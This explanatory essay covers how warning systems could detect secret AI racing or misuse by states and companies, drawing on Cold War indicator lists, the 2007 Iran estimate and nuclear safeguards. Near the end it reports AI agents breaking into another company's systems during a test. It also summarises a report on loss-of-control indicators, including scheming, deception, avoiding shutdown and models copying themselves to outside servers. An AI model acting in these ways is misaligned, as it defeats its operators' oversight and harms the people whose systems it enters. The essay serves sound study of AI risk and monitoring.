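# Detecting Hidden Intent to Race or to Misuse AI: How Indicators and Warning Systems Are Designed

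## What a warning system for hidden intent has to do

A warning system for hidden intent is a set of people, sources and rules for discovering what a state or company secretly plans while there is still time to act. Intelligence services built such systems in the Cold War to detect preparations for surprise attacks. Governments and companies now have a similar need to know whether a rival is secretly racing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) or intends to use it to attack, coerce or repress people.

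The existence and size of a data centre can be public while its user and purpose remain uncertain. One example is the campus that the Chinese company VNET runs near Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, a group of buildings full of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such sites through satellite images and public records, estimates in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) that the campus can power 221 megawatts of computing equipment, and projects 700 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027, at a cost of $26.5 billion. VNET announced its deal with the city government in 2024, and it describes the campus as built for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, owns and uses the chips, but marks this as "speculative". Even if the user were confirmed, the purpose would still be unclear, because companies may experiment on,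 train and deploy models in the same data centre, as Epoch AI notes in its general description of these sites.

So the same buildings fit at least three explanations. The first is ordinary commercial growth, which has considerable evidence behind it. Beijing has been moving computing westward, and The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) says one inland province attracts data centres with its cool climate and renewable energy. Wind and solar power also drew the government's programme to the county in Hebei where Alibaba has its own campus, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). The second explanation is a state-led race. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) calls the Chinese build-out "not a market trend" but a state-driven campaign, with the Chinese military as a central beneficiary. Strider sells intelligence on such threats,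 so its report is better evidence that people hold this view than that the view is correct. The third explanation is preparation for cyber attack. A column in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (2026), assumes that Washington and Beijing would both value AI that discovers software vulnerabilities or strengthens their own cyber operations. The chips that answer customers' questions by day could do that work at night, and a photograph of the roof would not show the difference.

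### Capability, activity and intent

*Capability* is what an actor could do with what it has. *Activity* is what the actor is doing that others could in principle observe, such as pouring foundations or switching on chillers. *Intent* is what the actor plans to do and why, whether or not it has started. At Ulanqab, the chips are a capability, the construction is an activity, and the intent is in the minds and files of the people who ordered both.

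Capability is hard to measure, even at a site that has been studied closely. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the working chips at Horinger, another campus in Inner Mongolia, are equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common American AI chip. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the upper end is almost four times the lower.

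A warning system has to assess intent as well as capability. An old military precept holds that intelligence should estimate only what an enemy can do, not what he intends. Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook first written for American intelligence analysts in the early 1970s, accepts this for a commander in the field, who must prepare for whatever the opposing army can do, but rejects it as a limit on what governments may ask. After a surprise attack, officials complain that nobody told them it was coming, and rarely that analysts miscounted the tanks. Intent also matters with AI because the capability is general and every owner of a large data centre has some of it, so a system that warned on capability alone would never stop warning.

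*Racing* means pushing for more capable AI as fast as possible to gain or keep a lead, at the expense of safeguards or agreed limits. A company can train a bigger model every year without racing if it tests each one properly. It is racing if it drops the tests to release before a rival does, and so is a state that trains past a limit in an agreement it has signed. Neither has to intend harm. The Indian Express column describes a collective action problem in which a company that holds back alone may give its competitors an advantage, and countries face the same problem with each other.

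*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to attack, coerce, repress or seize power unlawfully. This definition excludes unintended events, even those that look very like an attack from outside. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at the American developer OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face told it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had to decide whether anyone in America intended the break-in. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026), finds it unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate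 attack was under way.

An intent is *hidden* when the actor conceals it from, or misstates it to, those who are entitled to know or are trying to find out. Plenty of racing is open and takes no warning system to detect, as when President Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Racing becomes hidden when an actor conceals the whole project, or when the project is public but the actor lies about its purpose or about the safeguards it has dropped. Both forms have plausible examples. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* relays a Bloomberg investigation into plans for a site with 115,000 Nvidia chips that Chinese firms may not buy without an American licence. None of the people familiar with the US government's own inquiries told Bloomberg that they had known of the plans. An actor may also be misstating its purpose. China says in public that it cares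 more about spreading AI through its economy than about frontier research, but the Los Angeles Times reports that US officials have evidence of attempts by groups with links to China to copy or steal leading American models. A warning system would need to determine whether the state directs those attempts, which would mean that its real plan differs from its stated one.

Misuse is hidden more often than racing, since an attacker usually gains from surprise. But a government that uses AI surveillance to repress its own citizens may do so openly.

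### Who watches whom

Four relationships come up again and again, and the view differs in each.

| Watcher | Watched | What the watcher can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Rival states | The broad shape of investment in chips and power; public statements; whatever its spies obtain | Which computations the chips perform, and for whom |
| A government | Developers (the companies that build the most capable models) on its territory | What the law obliges them to report; models they submit for testing | Much of what happens inside the company before a release; anything the company has itself failed to notice |
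| A developer | Its users | Requests, answers and account details on its own service | Who is really behind an account; what the user does elsewhere, or with a model from another source |
| A treaty body | The states that signed | Declared sites, and whatever the parties let inspectors or instruments examine | Undeclared sites; plans that break no rule yet |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of the first relationship. It separates unilateral methods, such as satellites and espionage, which don't need the watched state's consent, from cooperative ones, in which that state helps to prove its own good conduct. Unilateral methods give a state a rough picture of a rival's chips and power supply, but they don't reliably reveal the computations, which are what distinguish a chatbot from a cyber weapon.

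A government has more power over domestic developers because it can compel them to answer. But the US framework that the Trump administration came to support in the summer of 2026 is loose and covers the release of the most advanced systems. A developer can use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, which is known as internal deployment. Developers also can't report what they haven't noticed, as the Hugging Face case showed.

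Developers have the closest view of anyone because users type the evidence into the developers' own systems. The Indian Express mentions that Anthropic, another American developer, has reported attempts by malicious actors to use its model Claude. Developers can only see activity on their own services, so they receive nothing from someone who downloads a freely available model and runs it on a private computer.

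The treaty body is still hypothetical. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. One scheme would need special-purpose checking devices inside data centres, plus a jointly verified data centre that could examine sensitive records without revealing them to either side. Even this scheme would establish only that a party's activities comply with the rules, and a party could follow every rule while preparing to withdraw from the treaty.

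These limits already affect diplomacy. In September 2026, a week before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the Los Angeles Times reported that top US officials doubted whether any AI agreement with China could be credibly enforced or verified, and that Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate at all. Judging by the findings of Harack and colleagues, the doubt is reasonable about rules on computation today but too sweeping about "any" agreement, since they think states could already verify some kinds, such as a pooling of resources towards a shared goal. The summit produced a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking before the two leaders' next meeting in November, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable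 future", as The Straits Times reported. Until there is one, each government has to judge the other mostly from outside. A wrong judgement is harmful in either direction, since a state that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too.

### Why watchers start with compute

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, which let them add up different chips by performance. For example, Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5.

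A language model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training material well. Each adjustment takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, so training uses thousands of chips at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the Ulanqab campus has 123,000 H100-equivalents, which together perform about 2.4 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. If a training run needed 10²⁷ operations, a round figure chosen for illustration, the campus would finish in about seven weeks at full speed, which no real run reaches. A single H100 would need about 16,000 years.

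Running the chips for seven weeks at 221 megawatts uses roughly 250 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 20,000 or more American households use in a year. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which the operator has to remove with large cooling units that are visible from space. The spending is also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

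Harack and colleagues build their verification schemes around chips because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy the data and algorithms that AI also needs onto a disk. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread one training run over many small sites with little loss, and that better algorithms will get much more out of the same chips. If either comes true, a watcher who looks only for giant campuses will miss relevant activity. Even an accurate measurement of compute is primarily evidence of capability, and inferring intent from it takes further reasoning.

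### Indicators, indications and what they are worth

That reasoning begins with a list of indicators. An *indicator* is an event, named in advance, that would be more likely if the suspected intent were real. An *indication* is evidence that the event has occurred. The distinction comes from warning intelligence, where Grabo defines an indicator as a step that the adversary "should or may take in preparation for hostilities", and an indication as information that somebody is taking it. For example, an indicator of a secret state programme might be that the operator of a commercial campus turns away outside customers. A letter from one of those customers would be an indication. An indication can also be an absence, such as when a research group stops publishing.

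Writing the list beforehand matters because people disagree about what counts as a warning sign, and after the event they can interpret almost anything as one. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a planning session at which officers tried to define an unmistakable indicator of coming war. Each offered a definition that the others disputed, and after more than 90 minutes the argument was getting worse.

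If no single indicator is decisive, a watcher needs to measure how strongly each one supports the suspicion. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. For the campus that turns customers away, suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of campuses with a secret military programme would do this, and 20 percent of ordinary ones would too, perhaps because one large client has rented everything. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the suspicion.

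Whether a ratio of 3 justifies an alarm depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the suspected intent is among the actors watched, before any new evidence. Suppose that 20 campuses in 1,000 have a secret military programme, a base rate of 2 percent. Of those 20, 12 turn customers away, as do 196 of the 980 ordinary campuses. A watcher who raises the alarm at every campus that turns customers away will raise it 208 times and be right 12 times, a little under 6 percent. The evidence almost triples the probability of a secret programme, but the innocent explanation is still far more likely.

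Nobody has a count like the 20 in 1,000 for secret racing by states, because few states can train the largest models and the files that would show which of them had lied are closed. Analysts have to estimate the base rate using their own judgement, so two careful analysts who agree on every piece of evidence may still disagree about the warning because they started from different estimates.

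## Why intent is harder to establish than activity

Analysts who start from different base rates can still reach the same conclusion if the evidence is strong enough. Evidence of activity often is, as when overhead images show that a building exists. Evidence of intent is rarely strong enough to produce that agreement, and better imagery would not change this.

### Few traces and several purposes

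A plan can consist of a conversation between five people and a line in a budget, with no construction or heat to detect. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Sebastian Rosato, argues that even in an open democracy such as the United States, only a handful of people hold plans to use force, and that they want to keep those plans secret and can lie if pressed. An outside observer can try to learn what they said through a spy, an intercept or a talkative insider. Otherwise, the observer has to infer the plan from what the actor is visibly doing.

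Intent is hard to infer from activity because one activity can serve several purposes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state intent on racing has a 0.95 probability of building a large data centre, and a state with purely commercial motives has a 0.90 probability. A satellite photograph then clearly shows a large data centre. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, so an observer who had put the probability of racing at 10 percent should raise it to about 10.5 percent.

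Detection in this example is already perfect, so spending more on it would not help. Repeated findings would help little, because the watcher would need 41 independent findings of this strength to raise the probability that the state is racing from 10 percent to even odds. Real findings are seldom independent, since a state that builds one data centre for commercial reasons will probably build the next for the same reasons. The most informative thing the satellite could find is that there is no data centre. A racing state fails to build one with probability 0.05 and a commercial state with probability 0.10, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the probability that the state is racing to about 5 percent, provided that the state has not hidden the building somewhere else.

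A secret order to skip safety testing is much harder to see. Suppose 30 percent of racing states issue one and 3 percent of commercial states do. That is a likelihood ratio of 10, so a single confirmed order raises the suspicion that a state is racing from 10 percent to about 53 percent. Watchers would rarely get such evidence, and most racing states in the example never issue the order, but one confirmed order is stronger evidence than any number of photographs of the same roof.

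The result for the data centre depends on the commercial probability of 0.90, which is a judgement about economics. In a country with few customers for AI, an analyst might lower it to 0.50, and the ratio would rise to 1.9. The analyst can therefore learn more about the intent behind a campus from local demand for computing than from more satellite images.

### Plans that are unformed, changing or divided

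Intent can be hard to establish because a government may not have decided what to do, and even a perfect spy can't report a decision that nobody has made. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judged their adversaries, sorts perceived intentions into expansionist, opportunistic and content with the status quo. Opportunistic states are the difficult ones for a warning system because they would like more power and may have contingent plans for getting it, but don't pursue those plans while they expect to lose too much by doing so. A government might build computing capacity in this way, keeping military use open as an option without having decided on it, and its leaders could truthfully deny under oath that they planned misuse.

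Intentions can also change after a watcher has read them correctly. Rosato lists the ordinary causes as new leaders, existing leaders changing their minds, new technology and shifts in the balance of power. Growing power may be enough by itself. In a recent exchange about Chinese aims, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, point out that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities. A correct reading of intent can therefore become outdated, and this may happen sooner when an actor's capability is growing quickly, as AI developers' is.

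Intent is also hard to establish because the parties to a project may want different things from it. A provincial government may want a data centre for the tax revenue and its operator for the rent, while somebody in a defence ministry sees a useful reserve of computing power. None of them is lying about the purpose, but the data centre has no single purpose. British military planners had a similar difficulty in the 1930s. Yarhi-Milo reports that they found the timing of a German war hard to predict, partly because it depended on the balance between moderates and extremists among the Nazis.

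### Secrecy on both sides

An actor that plans aggression has good reason to look harmless until it is ready. Secrecy alone does not identify such actors. Rosato observes that peaceful states also conceal things, and sometimes act more aggressively than they feel, to deter attackers.

Developers also have their own reasons for secrecy. A company that has found a cheaper way to train a model will not tell its competitors. If foreign thieves are after its models, as US officials say they are, it also has good reason to restrict access to its building, separate its teams and say little about where it keeps its best systems. Any competent security consultant would recommend these measures, but a covert project would take them too, so they can look suspicious to an outsider.

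Openness is also ambiguous. A hostile actor can publish safety policies, welcome visitors to a site it has cleaned up, and sign statements that require nothing of it. The watcher has to judge how much an actor with something to hide would have to give up to make each gesture, which for most gestures is very little.

### Iran in 2007: a confident judgement and an admission

American intelligence agencies faced most of these problems at once when they assessed Iran's nuclear programme. In May 2005 they assessed "with high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Their next National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint judgement the agencies make, replaced that single claim with several, each with its own level of confidence. The government released the estimate's main judgements as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007).

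| Question | The agencies' answer in November 2007 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did Iran's military work on nuclear weapons until autumn 2003? | Yes, under government direction | High |
| Did Iran halt its weapons programme then? | Yes, for at least several years | High, though two bodies had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme |
| Had it restarted by mid-2007? | No | Moderate |
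| Was it keeping the option open? | Yes, at a minimum | Moderate to high |
| Did it intend to develop nuclear weapons? | "we do not know" | None given |
| Would it maintain the halt indefinitely? | Not enough intelligence to judge confidently | None given |

The agencies' confidence levels describe the evidence, not the probability of the event. High confidence generally means that the agencies had high-quality information or that the question allowed a solid answer, but they warn that such a judgement "is not a fact or a certainty". Moderate confidence means that the information was credible and plausible but not corroborated enough. Low confidence means that it was questionable or too fragmented to support solid inferences.

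The agencies had spent years trying to get better intelligence, and here they succeeded. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study for the CIA's own historians, reports that a June 2007 draft largely repeated the judgements of 2005. When significant new information came in, analysts went back over all the old evidence, checked whether Iran might have planted the new material, and added an annex of alternative hypotheses about its meaning. The final document had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes. It established that an activity had stopped, but the intent behind it remained unknown. If the agencies were right, Iran had already halted the programme about a year and a half before they called Iran "determined" in 2005.

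The visible activity did little to settle the matter. The agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and covert work on uranium. This excluded Iran's declared civil programme, which resumed enriching uranium in January 2006 while the weapons work remained halted. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched further, a bomb. Iran was also running research projects with commercial and conventional military uses, some of which would also have been of limited help with nuclear weapons.

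The agencies did commit themselves on one question of motive, judging with high confidence that Iran had halted mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its secret work was exposed. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, thought that the American invasion of neighboring Iraq might have frightened Iran's leaders instead. Both explanations fit a halt in 2003, but they differ on what Iran would do once American troops were tied down in Iraq, which is what governments most needed to know.

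The public reaction shows how easily people read a finding about activity as a finding about intent. President Bush called the opening sentence, about the halt, "eye-popping", and Iran's president celebrated a great victory. Few people read as far as the second clause, about keeping the option open. Yet Treverton found that senior intelligence officials kept repeating the estimate's main findings until early 2012. In January of that year, the director of national intelligence told Congress that the agencies still did not know whether Iran would eventually decide to build a bomb, and possibly nobody in Tehran knew either.

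### Whether states can know each other's intentions

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether cases like Iran's are typical. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. He notes that historians with access to the archives still debate whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or dominance in Europe. He also argues that great powers rarely cut their forces by much, because that would leave them vulnerable, and that they can't prove good faith by buying only defensive weapons, because nobody can distinguish those from offensive ones. Delegates to a disarmament conference ran into this problem in 1932. Past conduct is informative only if the leader, the goals and the circumstances have all stayed the same. Rosato concludes that the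 United States and China will compete whatever either of them says, because neither can rule out the worst about the other's intentions.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and colleagues replied to him in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2015). Glaser and Kydd belong to a school that thinks a state's behaviour can reveal its motives when a hostile state would lose more by it than a peaceful one. For example, passing up an easy conquest is a much greater loss for a state that wants the territory than for one that doesn't.

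Kydd turned this idea into a mathematical model, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) restates and then tests. Two states each choose whether to cooperate, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. If neither cooperates, both get 0. A state that cooperates alone loses 1. A benign state gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when it exploits the other's cooperation, and these two payoffs are reversed for a hostile state. The states play two rounds, and the first can have lower stakes than the second.

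Suppose each state thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, and the first round is worth half as much as the second. A hostile state can then expect 0.2 from exploiting the other immediately and 0.1 from behaving well now in order to cheat later, so it exploits immediately and reveals that it is hostile. A benign state can expect 0.2 from cooperating and 0.1 from refusing, so it cooperates, and after one round each state knows whether the other is hostile.

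This signal can fail if the stakes are different. If the first round is worth only a tenth of the second, a hostile state does better by pretending to be benign (0.34 against 0.04, provided the other side believes it), so good behaviour no longer distinguishes the two types. If the rounds are worth the same, cooperation is too risky even for a benign state (0 against 0.2). Kydd shows that some range of stakes between these extremes always works, however little the states trust each other at the start. This answers Rosato, but the range can be narrow. With the payoffs above, the first round must be worth 40 to 67 percent of the second when trust is 20 percent, and 20 to 25 percent when trust is 10 percent. Diplomats who don't know the other side's payoffs could easily miss that range.

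Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, and the results partly supported each school. As Kydd predicts, benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the model implies, even the most credible signals left them with considerable doubt, and low initial trust did more damage than it should have. One reason may be that observers interpret the same costly signal differently. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) challenge the common assumption that everyone who receives a costly signal will interpret it the same way.

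For someone designing a warning system, the two schools differ less than they seem to. Rosato denies that states can be *confident* about intentions, but a warning system can be useful with much less than confidence, as long as some evidence changes the probabilities. The disagreement that matters to a designer is over whether many weak clues add up to a strong one, which Rosato discusses in a later chapter, *Against Optimism*. They do if the clues are independent, which supports the optimists, but not if they all have the same innocent explanation, which supports Rosato. Clues about data centres mostly share one. His objection about weapons also applies more strongly to AI, because engineers can at least argue about whether a tank is defensive, while a chip will run whatever its owner loads.

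### What leaders and agencies have relied on

Even strong evidence is useful only if people notice it and take it seriously. Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to find out which evidence officials had used. Her three cases are British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American judgements of the Soviet Union during President Carter's term and President Reagan's second term.

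She compared three explanations of how observers infer intentions. The first is that they look at military capabilities, and the second is that they look at costly behaviour such as invasions and treaties. The third, her own "selective attention thesis", is that leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to different things. Her thesis fitted the cases best.

Leaders gave great weight to personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues drew conclusions from what Hitler told them in private and from his mood and manner. Meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped transform Reagan's view of Soviet intentions. Expensive or risky actions did change some minds, as the invasion of Afghanistan changed Carter's, but people disagreed about which actions were evidence of intent. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still saw the Soviet Union as merely opportunistic after the invasion.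 Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, continued to believe in Soviet expansionism throughout Gorbachev's concessions.

The agencies' staff knew how to count weapons and track an arsenal over time, and numbers made their reports look scientific, so they also used these counts to judge an adversary's intentions. Yarhi-Milo found that the American estimates were circular, because analysts assumed certain Soviet intentions to project future forces, then used those projections to infer Soviet intentions. The leaders made little use of these estimates when they judged what Moscow wanted. Stansfield Turner, who ran American intelligence under Carter, recalled that he had never met the Soviet leader and felt he had to concede that a president who had met him might understand him better.

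Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right, so her study can't show whether counting or meeting people is the better way to judge intent. All her cases involved democracies assessing dictatorships. In Britain, the Foreign Office had the main responsibility for political intelligence, which may partly explain why the military chiefs preferred numbers. Still, agencies that watch AI would be prone to the same habit because they can count chips and megawatts, while a president back from a summit will have formed his own impression of the other side.

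### Judging capability and ignoring intent

When intent is hard to establish, analysts can sometimes estimate only what an adversary can do. Grabo rejects this military precept for governments, but it works when the capability has few innocent uses and responding to it harms no innocent people. It also works when an adversary could change its mind faster than the watcher could prepare. For example, a town below a dam needs an evacuation plan whatever the dam's owner intends.

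Iran's slow step towards a bomb was accumulating enough enriched uranium, and the agencies could estimate when it would do so without knowing whether it intended to build one. They judged late 2009 the earliest possible date, though very unlikely, and some time between 2010 and 2015 more probable. Treverton thinks policymakers mainly wanted to know how worried to be about Iran's nuclear activities as a whole, and for that purpose the progress of the enrichment plant mattered more than the halt in weapons design.

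But a forecast from capability often contains a hidden assumption about intent. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942. They assumed that its leaders would wait until the army was ready. In November the British military attaché in Berlin, also reasoning from Germany's military strength, correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939, more than two years before the Chiefs' date, because the German army would then be at its peak.

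With a general-purpose technology, the precept fails more simply, because following it means flagging almost everybody. If 10 of the 100 states or companies that could afford a large data centre are racing, then under the earlier probabilities, an alarm that goes off whenever one of them builds such a centre will flag nine or ten of the racers and 81 of the others. Restricting the alarm to the very largest sites shortens the list, but it raises the proportion of racers on it only if racers build bigger sites than the others do.

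False alarms on this scale would also lead to bad policy. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building up strength and showing resolve. The same approach can frighten an insecure state into arming further, so a government that ignores motive will sometimes turn an insecure state into a rival.

Capability still helps analysts decide whom to watch. A state with a few hundred chips cannot race at the frontier, whatever its intent, so analysts can leave it alone until it acquires more.

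## Turning a suspicion into hypotheses and indicators

Once analysts have chosen whom to watch, they have to decide what to look for. A suspicion such as "they are up to something with all those chips" doesn't help, because nearly any news will seem to confirm it. Five steps turn it into a list of events that someone could observe:

1. Name the feared act: who would do it, what exactly they would do, and by when.
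2. List the innocent explanations for whatever raised the suspicion, in equal detail.
3. Work out what the actor would have to do under each explanation, guilty or innocent.
4. Strike out the steps that appear under all of them, and keep those that differ.
5. For each remaining step, write down what evidence would count as seeing it.

Much of this method comes from Cold War warning analysis, and the cases in Grabo's textbook show what goes wrong when analysts skip a step. In the summer of 1961, American analysts tried to predict how East Germany would stop its citizens from fleeing to the West through Berlin. The evidence suggested that it would close the routes into Berlin from the surrounding country. On 13 August it closed the border inside the city instead, and achieved almost total surprise. Either closure would have served the same purpose, so an analyst who named only the purpose could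 not have distinguished between them.

People most often leave out the second step, which is to consider alternative hypotheses. Grabo found it curious that intelligence analysts paid so little attention to these, since they are basic to science. The KGB's RYaN list of the 1980s, a set of supposed signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, is notorious for giving too little thought to innocent explanations. These explanations have to be specific. "Commercial growth" predicts almost nothing about a data centre, whereas "the owner needs it for a chatbot and will fill it with customers by next autumn" predicts that customers will be using it by then.

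A watcher who works out the steps an actor must take can identify the ones the actor can't hide. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and the equipment for whole missile regiments to Cuba, and not even a rumour of its preparations at home reached the West. But the force had to cross an ocean, and American analysts could tell only from the ships that something unusual was happening.

The last step keeps arguments about evidence from using up the time for action. Two North Vietnamese regiments arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, and the American analysts who tracked enemy units took ten months to accept that they were there. Once the analysts had accepted that Hanoi was sending whole regiments, they rarely took more than two months to accept later arrivals. A standard of proof agreed and written down beforehand might have prevented much of the extra delay.

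### How the Cold War lists worked

American agencies began compiling indicator lists in about 1948. They started with what any country must do before a war, such as supplying its troops and ordering the attack, then added what they knew of the adversary's doctrine. They also studied what the adversary had done in its most recent crisis, which Grabo thought theory could not replace. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, they refined their list for the Soviet Union in several ways. People writing a list for AI have no such crisis to study, since no state has yet broken a treaty limit on training, so they must rely more on logic and on analogies with other weapons.

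The lists grew long because general items were of little use to the people collecting evidence. An entry for "mobilization of manpower" might become a dozen specific actions. But Grabo warned that a major mobilisation might involve only a small fraction of the actions on a list, and that even the best collectors would see fewer still. A mostly empty list is therefore weak evidence that no mobilisation is under way. A high count is not enough to raise an alarm either, and Grabo wrote that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning."

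Grabo suspected that indicator lists were most useful while analysts were writing them, because the work forced people to study in detail how an adversary would prepare. Afterwards the lists mostly stayed in the safe. Officers in the field needed a few things to look for in their own area, and the same would be true for AI. A customs officer can use the model numbers of restricted chips, and a grid engineer can use a figure for unexplained electricity demand, but neither needs the whole list.

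Grabo preferred a chronology to any other method of organising incoming information. Analysts enter each fact or rumour under the date of the event it describes, not the date they heard it. A June report of a January chip shipment goes under January, where it may sit beside a resignation or a cancelled conference that nobody had connected with it. American analysts lacked this view in 1962, when the group studying Berlin and the Soviet Union worked largely separately from the group studying Latin America until the missiles were in Cuba.

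### Mapping the routes to a weapon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, works out the necessary steps more systematically, using a method called acquisition path analysis. Its analysts start with the material for a bomb, plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and trace every technically plausible route a particular state could take to obtain it. A state with a power reactor could extract plutonium from the spent fuel if it had a reprocessing plant. A state with a uranium mine could enrich the uranium if it had conversion and enrichment plants. The analysts compare each route with what the state has declared. If the state has declared no enrichment plant, the uranium route would require a secret one, and inspectors know what kind of building, equipment and imports to look for.

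*Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, 2014) describes this method as indispensable to the Agency's inspections. Groups of Agency staff use it to evaluate a state and plan how to inspect it, drawing on all the relevant information they have. One weakness is that estimates of how long a state would need to complete a route are uncertain and open to bias. Another is that inspectors can calculate their chance of noticing that material has gone missing from a declared plant, but specialists long considered it impossible to produce a similar figure for undeclared plants.

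The IAEA's stated aim is to judge a state's activity rather than its intent, even though path analysis seems to assume that the state wants a bomb. The Agency's *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014) gives the purpose as "to increase confidence that States are abiding by their safeguards obligations". Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), reviewing the history of safeguards, likewise conclude that the system is essentially one of verification, in which the Agency checks whether a state is complying with its undertakings.

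Critics have doubted that the practice is so neutral. The dispute concerned the "State-level concept", under which the Agency considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one plant at a time. Bytchkov and Carlson date the concept to 2004. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), from the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, places the height of the dispute in 2012–2014. A post on the blog Arms Control Law, *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG’s 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), predicted that the Agency would use subjective and political means to put some states on a "suspect" list. It would then "essentially assume your wrong intent" and follow up every conceivable route those states could take to a weapon.

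The second half of this complaint is weaker than the first. An analyst who assumes that a state wants a bomb, and traces the routes it could take to get one, learns what evidence to look for. This accuses nobody as long as the analyst treats the innocent explanations in the same way. But an unwritten suspicion about intent can affect the choice of which states to scrutinize. A body that monitored AI could reduce this danger by tracing the routes for every party with enough compute.

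In *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, Allen, Dreicer and colleagues held an exercise in November 2014 to test whether the method would work for arms control agreements as well as civil nuclear inspections. For AI, the routes would lead to a large training run instead of a quantity of uranium. They would need revising more often, because a better algorithm can quickly shorten a route, while the amount of material needed for a bomb changes slowly.

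### A list for loss of control over AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has already applied indications and warning to AI, though to detect threats from the AI system itself. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They propose seven indicators and describe eleven cases, some of which count towards more than one indicator, as evidence that such behaviour already occurs.

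| Indicator | Behaviour | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | 4 |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | 4 |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in people | 3 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that only matched the intended one in training | 2 |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | 1 |
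| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour after release | 1 |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond what the operator allowed | 0 |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state that all seven have occurred, but they assign no case to unauthorised resource acquisition. One of the eleven cases arguably qualifies, since it includes models that copied themselves to outside servers. They chose the indicators through expert judgement, drawing on four closed meetings with developers, researchers and policy specialists between April and October 2025, follow-up interviews, and two simulated crises. This is a sensible way to start a list, but it doesn't measure how often each behaviour occurs in systems that remain safely under control, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

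Tkeshelashvili and colleagues grade the overall situation, not each indicator, on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed. They take no position on the current level.

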